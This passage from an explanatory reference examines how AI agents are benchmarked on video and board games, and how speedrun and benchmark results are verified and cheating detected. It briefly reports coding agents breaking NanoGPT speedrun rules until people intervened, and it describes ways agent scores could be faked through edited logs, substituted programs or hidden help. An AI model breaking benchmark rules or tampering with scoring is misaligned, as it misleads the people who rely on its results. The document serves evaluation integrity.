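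The fivefold improvement also makes the extra tests look more useful than they were. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already reached 1,918 frames starting from nothing with one test per round, so most of its gain came from moving away from the slow run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better starting from nothing without the extra tests than starting from the slow run with them. The extra tests helped Kimi K3 more, and it finished about 500 frames faster than it had starting from nothing.

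With the extra tests, GLM 5.2 cut the time for the first level of *Super Mario Land*, a Game Boy platform game, from 5,643 frames to 2,314, which is within 3% of the human record. The agent took about 114 hours to find this run, which lasts about 39 seconds. It tested 220,000 runs, more than five times the 40,000 that 200 rounds of 200 tests would allow, so its result isn't directly comparable with the *SuperTux* results.

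Agents improved less on the other games. On *SuperTuxKart*, a racing game, they began with a 168-second lap and ended between 165 and 168 seconds. On *Civilization*, none of them improved on the starting run in 100 rounds.

A limit on attempts does little to restrict testing unless it also covers private copies of the game. In one version of the experiment with the maze game *Astray*, agents had no extra official tests, but they had the game itself, so they could load the maze and simulate runs on their own.

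Another weakness of the benchmark's overall averages is that if a model never beat the run it started with, Fujinuma and colleagues count that run's time as the model's own.

### Pokémon and Tuxemon

In the test for memorised knowledge, the ten models also started from existing runs, Opus 5's live run of *Pokémon* and a 105,400-frame run of *Tuxemon*. The gains on *Pokémon* were tiny, while GLM 5.3 cut the *Tuxemon* run by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 cut it by 5.9%. If knowledge of *Pokémon* had helped the models find faster routes, we might expect larger gains on *Pokémon* than on *Tuxemon*.

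But all ten models produced at least one *Pokémon* run faster than the original, whereas four never got a *Tuxemon* run to the goal. Familiarity may help a model edit a run without breaking it. The games could also differ in how easily an edit breaks a run, and the *Tuxemon* run may have had more time to save. The weak relation between the models' rankings on the two games doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would use starting runs equally far from the best known times and equally easy to edit.

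### Comparing edited runs with human records

The offline runs in *SpeedrunBench* resemble tool-assisted runs, so comparing them with live human records favours the agents. An agent that edits inputs doesn't need fast reactions. It can also keep the good part of a run and redo the rest, while a live player who makes a mistake near the end has to start again.

If an agent still can't match the live record, that is good evidence that it hasn't found the best route or movements. It doesn't show that the agent plans worse than a human maker of tool-assisted runs, because the human can watch every frame, while the agent may learn only how far its run got and how long it took.

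Beating a live record would show that the agent can find a very fast sequence of inputs, but not that it could play the sequence live. Makers of tool-assisted runs routinely beat live records. FractalFusion's *Sapphire* run takes about 22 minutes, while the live run of *Ruby* that inspired it took a little under 30. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the best live run is only two frames behind the best tool-assisted run under the same input rules. The advantage of editing varies so much that no standard correction would make the two kinds of run comparable.

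Some of the human records also don't quite match the agents' tasks. The *Pokémon* target of about 40,435 frames is the opening of a glitchless run of the whole game, and the whole run took 1 hour 43 minutes 40 seconds. A player in such a run may spend extra time early on to save more later, so a player who stopped at the first badge could probably be faster. In *Mario Kart 64*, the record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, while every model drove without shortcuts, so the gap comes more from the shortcut than from driving.

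The closest match comes from two experiments on *Super Mario Bros.* that began with tool-assisted runs, so they compare edited runs with other edited runs. Both gains were small. One experiment produced GPT-5.6 Sol's three-frame saving, and the other merged two nearly optimal runs, saving 26 frames compared with the faster of the two.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose an agent finishes a game with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The probability that it fails once is 1 − p, so the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

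1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, because the chance of failing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A video of the successful run would not show that the agent usually fails.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a ranking. An agent that wins half its games has a 75% chance of winning at least once in two attempts, while an agent that wins 10% of its games has about an 88% chance of winning at least once in 20.

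One remedy is to compare the average cost per win, including failed attempts. On average, the 10% agent needs ten attempts for each win and the 50% agent needs two. If an attempt costs $5 for the first agent and $20 for the second, a win costs an average of $50 for the first and $40 for the second.

The same problem affects times. On the opening of *Emerald*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. Publishing only the fastest run would make the model look much faster than it usually is. The rules of the PokéAgent Challenge did not limit how many runs a team could try before submitting one, so the competition times may also be the best of several.

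Speedrun records are the best of many attempts, and speedrunners are open about this. Leading *Super Mario Bros.* players can need thousands of attempts to beat their own best time, and they often restart as soon as a run goes badly. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a player who makes 1,000 attempts has only a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A speedrunning record is the best of many attempts, which is fair among speedrunners because everyone can try as often as they like. But comparing an agent's only run with such a record means comparing a typical result with an exceptional one. It is better to compare the agent's average time with the average human time, and its best time with the human record, ideally stating the number of attempts for both.

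Makers of tool-assisted runs already report something similar, the number of "rerecords", or times they went back to a saved state and continued from there. FractalFusion lists 22,420 for a 22-minute run, so the run took more than 22 minutes of play to make. The count doesn't measure all the work, since FractalFusion also wrote programs to search for useful inputs.

The formula gives only a rough estimate when attempts aren't independent. If an agent gets stuck at the same door every time, 20 attempts may be no better than one. If it learns from its failures, later attempts should be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

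### Learning from one attempt to the next

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with practice. Agents play a section of a little-known board game, made up almost entirely of cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the section once. Agents can keep notes for later playthroughs.

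The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed almost no learning. Over as many as 30 playthroughs, leading models stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. They managed their cards badly. A player's deck also serves as health and remaining time, and "fatigue" removes cards from it. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5.

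The agents also tried few kinds of deck, even though they could play repeatedly and most of their playthroughs didn't count towards the score. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not their only problem.

Newer models have superseded that finding. An agent now gets eight playthroughs for learning and two that count, and its score is the better of those two. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts from this the same model's score in a separate run of only two playthroughs, where it has to do well immediately. Both scores are the better of two playthroughs, so the longer run doesn't score higher merely because it has more attempts.

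At the end of July, the gains from extra playthroughs were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. Such gains are much better evidence of learning than a high score alone, which might come from skill the model already had.

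Taking the better of two playthroughs gives higher scores than averaging them. A player who is equally likely to score 6 or 10 averages 8, but the better of two playthroughs averages 9. Epoch AI warns that scores from the benchmark's first version, which used an average, are not directly comparable with later ones.

Picking the best result from several settings is also a kind of best-of-n, though testers may not notice it. For a while, Epoch AI ran each model with two limits on how long its context could grow before the model had to summarise it, and reported the better result. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch AI no longer tests new models with both limits, but the leaderboard keeps the better result from older runs.

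In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarizing a researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI called the approach legitimate but banned the card from its main test because it let players avoid much of the planning the benchmark was meant to measure. It plans to keep testing new models with the card as a separate experiment, much as speedrunners keep a category that allows a powerful glitch.

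Leading models can now score above the median human on average, and occasionally match the top human score of 21 out of 21. The human figures come from 13 people who completed the experiment under similar conditions. Comparing how much people and models learned is harder, because a person can't forget the game and start again. Epoch AI instead compares each person's scored playthroughs with their first two. This comparison may exaggerate human learning, because people knew that their first playthroughs usually wouldn't count.

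Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs as a standard test because the extra ones made little difference. But average performance does rise with time on ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 varied tasks that each allow at least 12 hours of work. The rise closely follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale. Stopping two agents at different points on that curve could make the slower learner look better.

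## How runs are verified and cheating is found

Rules about time and attempts are useful only if somebody can check that a run followed them. *All Proof of Work But No Proof of Play* (Tirmazi, 2025) lists the traditional ways of checking a speedrun: human observers on site, forensic analysis of the sound, and mathematical analysis of the game. It also describes Tirmazi's attempts to prove cryptographically that a run was authentic, and ways to get around them. The main difficulty is that the player controls the machine that produces the evidence. AI developers usually control the harness too, and some also control the model.

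### What a speedrun submission can show

A runner usually submits a video and states the time, category, platform and game version. Rules vary between communities, but the baseline is unaltered footage of the entire run, according to VICE's *Huge ‘Minecraft’ Streamer ‘Dream’ Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal*. This footage lets moderators see where the run starts and ends, which route the player took and whether any visible trick breaks the category's rules.

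Sound helps moderators find cuts. A cheater can join two recordings at a moment when the picture looks the same in both, but the music will usually jump. Speed Demos Archive generally rejects videos without sound or with other music mixed in.

Some communities also want to see the player's inputs, either through a camera pointed at the hands or in an on-screen display. This makes it harder to pass off a prerecorded run as live play. A community can also require particular software, such as a program that records the time or lists the modifications a player has installed. Each kind of evidence has gaps:

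| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full video | Skipped sections, wrong category | A modified game that looks normal |
| Game sound | Cuts that make the music jump | Cuts where the music restarts anyway |
| Visible inputs | Prerecorded inputs, banned turbo buttons | A modified game, a faked display |
| On-screen timer | Confusion about when the player started | Edited footage, a timer started late |
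| Required software | Banned modifications, altered settings | Tampering with the software itself |

Moderators can retime a run instead of accepting the time on the runner's timer. They find the frames where the run starts and ends and calculate the time under the community's rules. The result can differ a lot. Cecil and Brown report in *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun* that a run of the role-playing game *Diablo* by the player xavier_sp took 5:00.87 by one method and 4:36 when a verifier from Speed Demos Archive timed it.

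Speed Demos Archive's rules allow it to take down a published run, however old, if doubts arise about its validity.

### Replaying a tool-assisted run

Checking a tool-assisted run is much simpler. Its maker submits a file of timed inputs and identifies the exact game and emulator. Anyone who has both can play the file back and see whether it finishes the game, because the same inputs from the same starting state should give the same result. The replay can go wrong on a different version of the emulator. For example, if the game draws one fewer random number, enemies may behave differently from then on.

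This check makes it pointless to hide a splice. Makers of tool-assisted runs openly combine the best version of each section, but the finished list of inputs has to work from beginning to end, so they can't cut out a difficult part of the game as they could in an edited video.

A replay does not show how somebody produced the inputs. By 1999 a modified version of *Doom* let players record demos in slow motion and over several sessions, and such a demo could complete a level just as well as one recorded live. This is not a problem for tool-assisted runners, who don't claim to have played live, but it is a serious one for agent benchmarks, which are meant to measure what the model can do.

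### The *Minecraft* investigation of 2020

In October 2020 the YouTube star Dream submitted a *Minecraft* run that was then the fifth fastest in its category, which used random worlds and banned glitches. His luck over many attempts was suspicious, but moderators could not have judged that from the video of one run.

A *Minecraft* player needs up to 12 "eyes of ender" to open the last portal. Each is made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. In the version Dream played, the fastest way to get pearls was to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give a random item in return. The rods come from enemies called blazes, which drop a rod half the time.

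The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) covers six consecutive livestreams in which Dream got pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 blazes. In the game's files, pearls have a weight of 20 out of 423, so the chance per trade is about 4.73%. With the same number of attempts, a player would average about 12.4 pearl trades and 152.5 rods.

Any exact number of successes is fairly unlikely, so the moderators calculated the chance of getting at least as many as Dream did. Statisticians call this the upper tail of the binomial distribution. For the pearls, with p = 20/423, it is:

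P(42 or more) = sum over k from 42 to 262 of C(262, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁶²⁻ᵏ

The powers give the probability of one order of k successes and 262 − k failures, and C(262, k) is the number of possible orders. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the same method gives a 20.5% chance of exactly six heads and a 37.7% chance of six or more.

The probability is about 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 114 billion for the rods. These figures assume that the moderators chose the streams at random and decided beforehand how much data to collect. But somebody had probably picked these streams because they looked lucky, and Dream had stopped making such attempts after a personal best, which good luck makes more likely.

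To correct for the stopping point, the moderators imagined a dishonest investigator who recalculates after every trade and stops when the result looks suspicious enough. For example, suppose an investigator checks a coin after every toss and reports it as soon as a fair coin would have less than a 5% chance of landing at least that many heads. Heads on all of the first five tosses would be enough, as would seven heads in eight tosses. A fair coin has a 5.1% chance of being reported within eight tosses, compared with 3.5% if the investigator checks only after the eighth.

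The moderators then allowed for the choice of streams. Dream had streamed such attempts 11 times, which gives 66 possible sets of consecutive streams, counting single streams. They treated each set as an attempt and calculated the chance of at least one success. They did the same for the choice of runner, assuming 1,000 runners might have attracted similar attention.

| After allowing for | Pearls | Rods |
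| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| The stopping point | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| The choice of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | No correction |
| The choice of runner | 1 in 1.2 million | No correction |

The moderators combined the two results using Fisher's method, which gives a probability of x(1 − ln x), where x is the product of the two probabilities. The product alone would be too small, because other pairs of results, such as worse luck with pearls and better luck with rods, could be just as extreme. The combined probability is about 1 in 680 trillion.

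Finally, the moderators allowed for somebody having checked many kinds of luck and reported only the worst two. They assumed ten kinds, which make 90 ordered pairs, and multiplied the probability by 90 to get the final figure of 1 in 7.5 trillion. News reports often quoted numbers from different stages of the calculation. VICE's 1 in 177 billion, for example, is the figure for pearls alone before any correction.

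The most debatable decision is not correcting the rods for the choice of streams and runner. The moderators reasoned that people had picked the streams for their pearls and looked at the rods only because of that. Applying both corrections to the rods as well counts the same choices twice in Dream's favour, but the final figure is still about 1 in 160 million, so luck remains a very poor explanation.

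The figure of 1 in 7.5 trillion is an upper limit on the chance that any runner would ever look this lucky if nobody had changed the odds. It is not the probability that Dream was innocent, which also depends on how likely it was beforehand that somebody would change them. Even if that chance was only one in a million, altered odds would be millions of times more likely than luck, provided that they would usually produce results like these.

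The Minecraft Speedrunning Team also examined the game's code to see whether a bug could explain Dream's results. Piglin trades use a random number generator that many other parts of the game call thousands of times between updates. Each blaze gets a new generator, with a starting value taken partly from the computer's clock. A single bug would be unlikely to affect both, and other leading runners had much more ordinary results. The moderators concluded that Dream's game had been modified.

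The moderators rejected Dream's time of 19:24. Their announcement, reproduced in ManaCube's *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results*, called the run "as illegitimate as any run we have ever rejected". They had asked for the folder containing his modifications, but he said he had deleted it. The folder would have been weak evidence of innocence, because he could have changed its contents after the run.

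### Dream's reply and admission

Dream hired an anonymous astrophysicist through a consulting website and published a 19-page reply. According to Kotaku, the reply concluded simply that Dream had been lucky. The moderators answered that the astrophysicist's mistakes favoured Dream, but the probability in the reply still suggested a modified game.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), who had not studied the dispute himself, passed on an unnamed expert's view in a blog post also titled *Dream Investigation Results*. The expert found the moderators' analysis "trivial but impressive" and was less impressed by the reply. Commenters on the post said the reply's own estimate was between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

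Several of them objected to how the reply handled stopping. A player may stop trading once he has enough pearls, so a single attempt can end on a success more often than chance would suggest. But the moderators had pooled the trades from many attempts, including failed ones. When the player starts trading again in the next attempt, the sequence continues as if he had never stopped. Only the stopping point of the whole data set can create a bias, and the moderators had already corrected for that.

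On May 30, 2021, Dream admitted that he had used "a disallowed modification" during about six of his livestreams. He said that a developer had made it for his other videos, to save time collecting items, and that he hadn't known it was active. He also called the moderators "mostly right".

The admission confirms the moderators' statistical conclusion that somebody had changed the odds. Neither the admission nor any calculation based on the trades could show whether Dream knew.

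### The *Diablo* record

Investigators didn't need statistics to discredit a 2009 *Diablo* record, because they could show that no legitimate game matched the video. The runner, known as Groobo, had finished in 3 minutes 12 seconds in a "segmented" category, where players save the game between sections and can retry each section as often as they like. All the sections must still come from one continuous playthrough. Speed Demos Archive accepted the run after a discussion mostly about video quality.

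In January 2024 another *Diablo* runner asked Allan Cecil, who leads the TASBot community, to make a tool-assisted run of the game. The team they formed planned to use Groobo's route but noticed details in his video that didn't make sense. Cecil and Brown describe the team's findings.

When a player starts a new game, *Diablo* uses the date and time, accurate to the second, to generate a seed for each of its 16 dungeon levels. It builds each level from its seed and stores the seeds in the save file, so reloading the game can't change a level's layout. In Groobo's video, the stairs down were remarkably close to the entrance on each of the first nine levels.

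The valid dates allow about 2.2 billion different games. Over several weeks, the team searched all of them, along with about as many that would need an impossible date. None contained the sequence of levels in the video. The team then looked for each level separately and found exact matches for 13 of the 16, plus a partial match for level 9. Only levels 7 and 8 came from the same game, so the video combined at least 13 playthroughs. Groobo had started all of these games between December 22 and 24, 2008.

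This is stronger evidence than the *Minecraft* probability, because unmodified *Diablo* could not produce those levels in one game, while unmodified *Minecraft* could in principle give a player 42 pearls in 262 trades.

Other details suggested the same thing. The title screen was from version 1.09 of the game, but the main menu was from version 1.00. Groobo also used a glitch that the developers had removed in version 1.07. A ring vanished from the hero's inventory and later came back. The music skipped just before a shopkeeper spoke.

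The team also rebuilt the last fight as a tool-assisted run. With the same level seed and the same actions, the monsters should have behaved exactly as they did in the video, but after a second and a half they began to act differently. The two fights matched only when the team raised the damage of the hero's fireballs from 38–91 points to 78–129. That higher range fits a level 26 character, but the amount of magic the hero used in the video fits level 12.

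Groobo replied that he had always presented the run as "segmented/spliced", and Cecil and Brown accept that he may not have meant any harm. His explanation could account for some of the cuts, but not the fireballs or level 9. The monster positions on that level appear only in games that start in 2056 or 2074, and *Diablo* doesn't accept dates after 2038.

Speed Demos Archive removed all of Groobo's *Diablo* runs on September 10, 2024, and offered to restore them if he could provide something concrete in his defence. Guinness World Records, which also listed the run, had passed the team's analysis to its records department but had not removed the listing.

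The time itself was possible, as the team later showed with a tool-assisted run that takes 1:46 by the archive's timing. In 2018, by contrast, record keepers threw out Todd Rogers's time of 5.51 seconds in the racing game *Dragster* after an experiment showed that even a tool-assisted run couldn't match it. Tool-assisted runs can therefore expose an impossible record, but they can't confirm that a player achieved the time claimed.

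### What a replay proves about an agent

A harness can record every input an agent makes, so benchmark organisers can check a run by replaying it, as they would a tool-assisted one. When outsiders submit a model to *jevman*, Opper AI's benchmark based on *Pac-Man*, an automated system replays every submitted game and checks the score, but Opper AI still labels the results "self-reported".

That label is right. At each junction, the game sends a description of the maze to a web address and waits up to two seconds for a direction. The developer could put an ordinary search program at that address instead of the model, and the replay would look the same. The developer could also run the benchmark many times and submit only the best set of games.

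The replay also can't show whether the model or the harness chose a move. In *jevman*, a simple backup rule chooses the direction when the model takes too long to answer. Opper AI counts these moves separately, which it can do only because it records more than the path through the maze.

A developer has to provide more evidence to show that a model chose its moves unaided. Reviewers need the exact versions of the model, harness and game, plus the settings and the seed. If the model runs on a company's servers, they also need the date of the run, because the company may change the model without changing its name.

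Full logs should contain everything the harness sent to the model, every reply, and every tool call and input. A reviewer can then match each button press to the reply that caused it. Logs can also expose unintended help. Fable 5's notes contained information about Oak's Parcel too early, and agents' reports revealed the leaked names in *CausalGame*. But a developer can edit logs or leave out failed attempts.

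The *Minecraft* method could help catch such omissions in games with known odds. If a developer reloaded the game after every bad trade and deleted those trades from the logs, the remaining trades would look too lucky. The method wouldn't work for a game like *Portal*, where progress hardly depends on luck.

A code audit shows what a harness can do. The blogger who read nine Pokémon harnesses found hidden coordinates that a viewer couldn't have seen on a stream. But a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the developer ran that version or whether a person stepped in during the run.

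The organiser can deal with both problems by starting the agent and watching a new run. The model will rarely make the same moves again, so the organiser has to compare results instead of inputs. One failed rerun is weak evidence of cheating, because an agent that rarely finishes a game can still win honestly.

### Held-out games

Even an honest rerun can mislead if the developer has prepared the agent for the test. In an extreme example, the ARC Prize Foundation's demonstration harness replays human moves, so it would pass both a replay check and a rerun on the public games. It would have no moves to replay on a game nobody had recorded.

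Testing on held-out games also reveals less obvious preparation. Without held-out games, Lehmann and Vahdati could have mistaken most of the gain from revised harnesses for general improvement.

Organisers have to keep the games secret, which becomes harder each time they use them. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the games to its maker's servers, and publishing a replay of a hidden game reveals it to everyone. Organisers can replace the games after each test, but they then have to show that the new ones are equally difficult.

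Even when the games are secret, developers who know the format can train an agent on imitations, so the games may be partly familiar to it. A good score on held-out games is strong evidence that the agent didn't memorise those games, but weaker evidence of how well it would play other kinds of game.

### How ARC Prize checks scores

ARC Prize uses most of these safeguards. It tests commercial models itself, so it doesn't have to trust a company's logs. It also keeps web search off to avoid leaking the hidden games.

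Outside developers have a separate route to the verified leaderboard. They must publish their full solution as open source and package it to start with one click and finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize reads the code, replaces the public games with semi-private ones and runs the program with its own accounts. This is close to an ideal rerun, but ARC Prize offers it only to a few exceptional entries.

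| Safeguard | What ARC Prize does | What remains unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public replays | Shows a model's moves in each game | Why the model chose them |
| Semi-private games | Tests models on unpublished games | Whether earlier tests exposed those games |
| Agreement rule | Compares an outside entry's scores on public and semi-private games | Differences of up to 15 points |
| Single run | Reports one run without averaging | How much of the score is luck |
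| Spending cap | Limits a run to $10,000 | How the system would do with more money |
| Code audit | Looks for rule violations and unknown services | What a hosted model does on its maker's servers |
| Sanctions | Can remove scores, publicise the removal and ban the entrant | Cheating that nobody notices |

To protect the semi-private games, ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to keep data from the tests. It admits that some data could still leak and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats narrowing as a possible sign of a leak.

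That warning sign makes sense when models score higher on the public games. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the Foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private games, so a leak that raised those scores further would widen the gap. Once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets, as the leading models can with the right harness, there is almost no gap to monitor.

ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score from an outside entry only if the public and semi-private results are within 15 percentage points of each other. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 points for ARC-AGI-2.

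The rule is useful for high scores. An entry with 99% on the public games needs at least 84% on the semi-private ones, which would be very hard to reach with memorised solutions. But an entry with 14% on the public games could score zero on the semi-private ones and still pass. An entry that scored 40% on the public games and 60% on the semi-private ones would fail, although a better result on unseen games is no sign of overfitting.

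Using a single run stops anyone from picking the best of several attempts at the same setting, but then nobody can tell how much the score would vary. If official scores vary as much as they did when Lehmann and Vahdati retested an unchanged harness, one model's lead of 3 or 4 points over another means little. ARC Prize also tests models at several levels of reasoning effort, so a company that quotes only the highest score is still choosing from several runs.

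A spending cap makes results easier to compare and keeps testing affordable, but only if the organisers enforce it. The GPT-6 Astra runs all exceeded the cap, so a reader who relied on the written policy would underestimate their cost.

AI labs are among the ARC Prize Foundation's donors. To limit conflicts of interest, the Foundation publishes their names, gives them no special access and excludes staff with a personal interest in a lab from decisions about it. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but doesn't check every result. If the Foundation suspects a violation, its board consults the panel and then recommends what to do. Bans may deter a company that wants future scores, but they can't undo the publicity from a false score.

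The community leaderboard has far less protection. ARC Prize reviews entries lightly and asks that they be general-purpose and reproducible, but doesn't normally rerun them. Five of the 22 entries have verified scores, all on the semi-private sets of the two older benchmarks. All 14 ARC-AGI-3 entries use the public games, and ARC Prize leaves it to readers to check the outside developers' scores. Checking Tycho's 100% would cost about $3,000 if the reported figure is right.

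## Writing rules for a long-horizon agent benchmark

Many disputes over speedruns and agent scores began with a trick or setting that the rules didn't mention. Anyone designing a new benchmark can settle some of these cases before the first run. Two competitions to train a neural network quickly have already tried to do this. MLPerf is a formal contest, mainly between companies that sell computing hardware. The NanoGPT speedrun is informal and open to anybody with access to the right machine.

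### MLPerf's Closed and Open divisions

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. In the training benchmarks, entrants train a model to a set quality, and the score is the time this takes. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two divisions. Entrants in the Closed division must use the same model as the organisers' reference program, so that the times compare hardware and software, while those in the Open division may use a different model.

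Companies can also submit unusual or early results to Open. AMD launched a new chip six weeks before the deadline for a 2025 round and entered a language-model test in Open, calling its results preliminary.

Keeping the model the same doesn't isolate the effect of the chip. A statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) credits AMD with a 3.5-fold gain since its first training entry, but AMD had changed both its chip and the number format it used for calculations. The gain reflects both changes, just as a game agent's score reflects both the model and its harness.

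Training times vary by chance, so entrants repeat each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that the averages are still uncertain by about 2.5% on image tests and 5% on others. It also adjusts the time if a run reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference program normally needs.

Under a 2024 version of MLCommons' review rules, every entrant reviews at least one rival's entry, and an objection has to cite the lines of code and the rule they break. If the committee can't reach "grudging consensus", each organisation gets one vote, even on its own entry. As a last resort, a random number generator breaks the tie. An entrant who loses has to fix the problem, and if the fix isn't good enough, the committee can ask for the entry to move to Open or be withdrawn. The committee may overlook an error worth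 less than 2% if it doesn't affect the order.

Rivals know the tricks and have every reason to look for them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. MLCommons relies on a "balance of interests" among the competitors on its committee rather than trying to avoid such conflicts of interest.

The weakness is that the committee's debates, votes and specific decisions are confidential. Outsiders know how a dispute should proceed but can't follow one as they could follow the argument over rubber bands in *Ocarina of Time*. The committee's decisions also set no precedent, although the organisers are supposed to write the lessons into the rules. After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a result, and a public change log records corrections and invalidated results.

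### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, hosts a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* records the rules as of February 2025. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed set of web text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. At 3.28, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%.

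Contestants may not change the stream of training or test tokens or add certain settings that make the program slow to prepare. Otherwise, "anything and everything is fair game".

The first entry in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was under 3 minutes, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes its fall to 2 minutes 20 seconds in autumn 2025. Contestants publish their code, so each starts from the previous record. Upgrading a standard software library set one of the records, cutting the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

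When the target is fixed, contestants can use improvements in quality to finish sooner. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes an 81.2-second record by three Yale students. After dozens of failed experiments, they added a small adjustable gate to the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. The model then learned more per step, so they could cut 30 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds.

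The same program gives a slightly different loss each time, so a contestant could repeat a run until one dipped below 3.28. To prevent this, the rules require enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with p below 0.01. A suitable test divides the margin by its standard error:

t = (3.28 − average loss) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of runs)

If ten runs average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0015, t is about 3.2 and p is about 0.006, which is good enough. Four runs with the same average and spread give a t of 2 and a p of about 0.07, so the contestant would need more runs.

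Someone could still pass the test by trying many versions. Out of 100 versions that were each exactly at the target, about one would pass by luck. Jordan validated the students' record, and a similar check could catch a version that passed this way.

The contest has publicly handled at least two awkward cases. In one, on January 20, 2025, a contestant reported a time of 2.77 minutes when the official record was 2.992. The run used a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This nearly halved the model's vocabulary, and so the work of predicting each token, but it broke the rule about tokens. The organisers kept the run out of the records but listed it separately as "very interesting, and worth including".

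In the other case, one setting saved about 3 seconds of the timed run but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. After the 21st record, the organisers banned the setting. They also began timing ten previously untimed training steps, which added another 0.85 seconds. They then retimed the 21st record under the new rules, and it went from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. The holder kept the record, and later contestants had a fair time to beat.

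### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The record history also became a test for AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks. In each, the agent gets the program behind one record and has to match the next record's improvement. It may also get hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. The models of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

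That finding no longer reflects what AI can do. Wang (2026) reported in June that AI-driven work by the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the first entry. Finding a new improvement is also better evidence of ability than reproducing an old one, because newer models may have trained on the public solutions to all 19 tasks.

How much an agent did by itself is a separate question. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set two coding agents to work on the speedrun and intervened about 100 times. Most interventions only checked what an agent was doing, but people also stepped in when agents broke the rules, spent too long on one method or needed restarting. An early reminder to keep improving on each new record mattered a lot, though the agents' written instructions had included this from the start.

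### A rule sheet for *Pokémon Emerald*

The rule sheet below is a proposal written for this reference, and no benchmark uses it. It covers the same stretch of *Pokémon Emerald* as the PokéAgent competition, from a new game to the first gym leader, Roxanne.

| Part | Proposed rule | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How often does the agent beat Roxanne, and how much game time does it need? | Readers treating the score as a measure of learning unfamiliar games |
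| Start and end | Each attempt loads the same new-game save. Timing runs from the first frame of control to the frame on which the game records the badge. | Arguments over timing, false claims of victory |
| Observations and tools | The game sends only its picture and accepts only button presses, at most five per step. Web access is off. | Hidden coordinates, help from online guides |
| Harness category | Fixed: the organisers' harness, with notes and summaries. Provider's own: general memory settings that any customer can use. Open: any software or training. Models in the second category must also play in the first. | Credit going to the model for the harness's work |
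| Glitches | Anything the agent achieves with permitted button presses counts. It may not touch the emulator, the scorer or files outside its own workspace. | Tampering, accusations of cheating over an unwritten rule |
| Seeds | Before each attempt the game runs for a secret number of frames. All entries in a round get the same ten numbers. | Replaying a memorised list of inputs |
| Attempts | Ten attempts count, and the organisers publish all of them. Each ends after a million frames or $100. | Showing only the best run |
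| Clocks | The game pauses while the agent thinks. Entries rank by number of finishes, then by median frames. The results also give real time, steps, tokens and cost. | Ranking servers by speed |
| Human help | Nobody may help during an attempt. Entrants disclose all practice on the game and any changes they made because of it. | Repairs aimed at one obstacle |
| Evidence | Entrants supply exact versions and full logs, with a frame number for every input. Organisers replay every attempt and rerun the leading entries. | Edited logs, missing attempts, a person playing |
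| New exploits | A result stands under the rules in force at the time. Within 30 days reviewers accept the exploit, ban it from the next version or give it a separate list. | Bans that turn old records into cheating |

The proposed rule on observations is stricter than PokéAgent's. According to Karten and colleagues, the Hamburg team's networks received the hero's coordinates, and Anthonys read the walkable tiles from the game's memory. Deepest planned its routes using only tiles it had already seen. All three teams were on the same list, although Deepest had to work out more for itself. Under the proposed rule, all three would have to work out the hero's position from the picture.

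Banning web access handicaps agents less than one might expect. Karten and colleagues found that using a Pokémon wiki sometimes made their own agent perform worse, because the agent found contradictory advice or advice for a different version of the game. They left the wiki out of their baselines.

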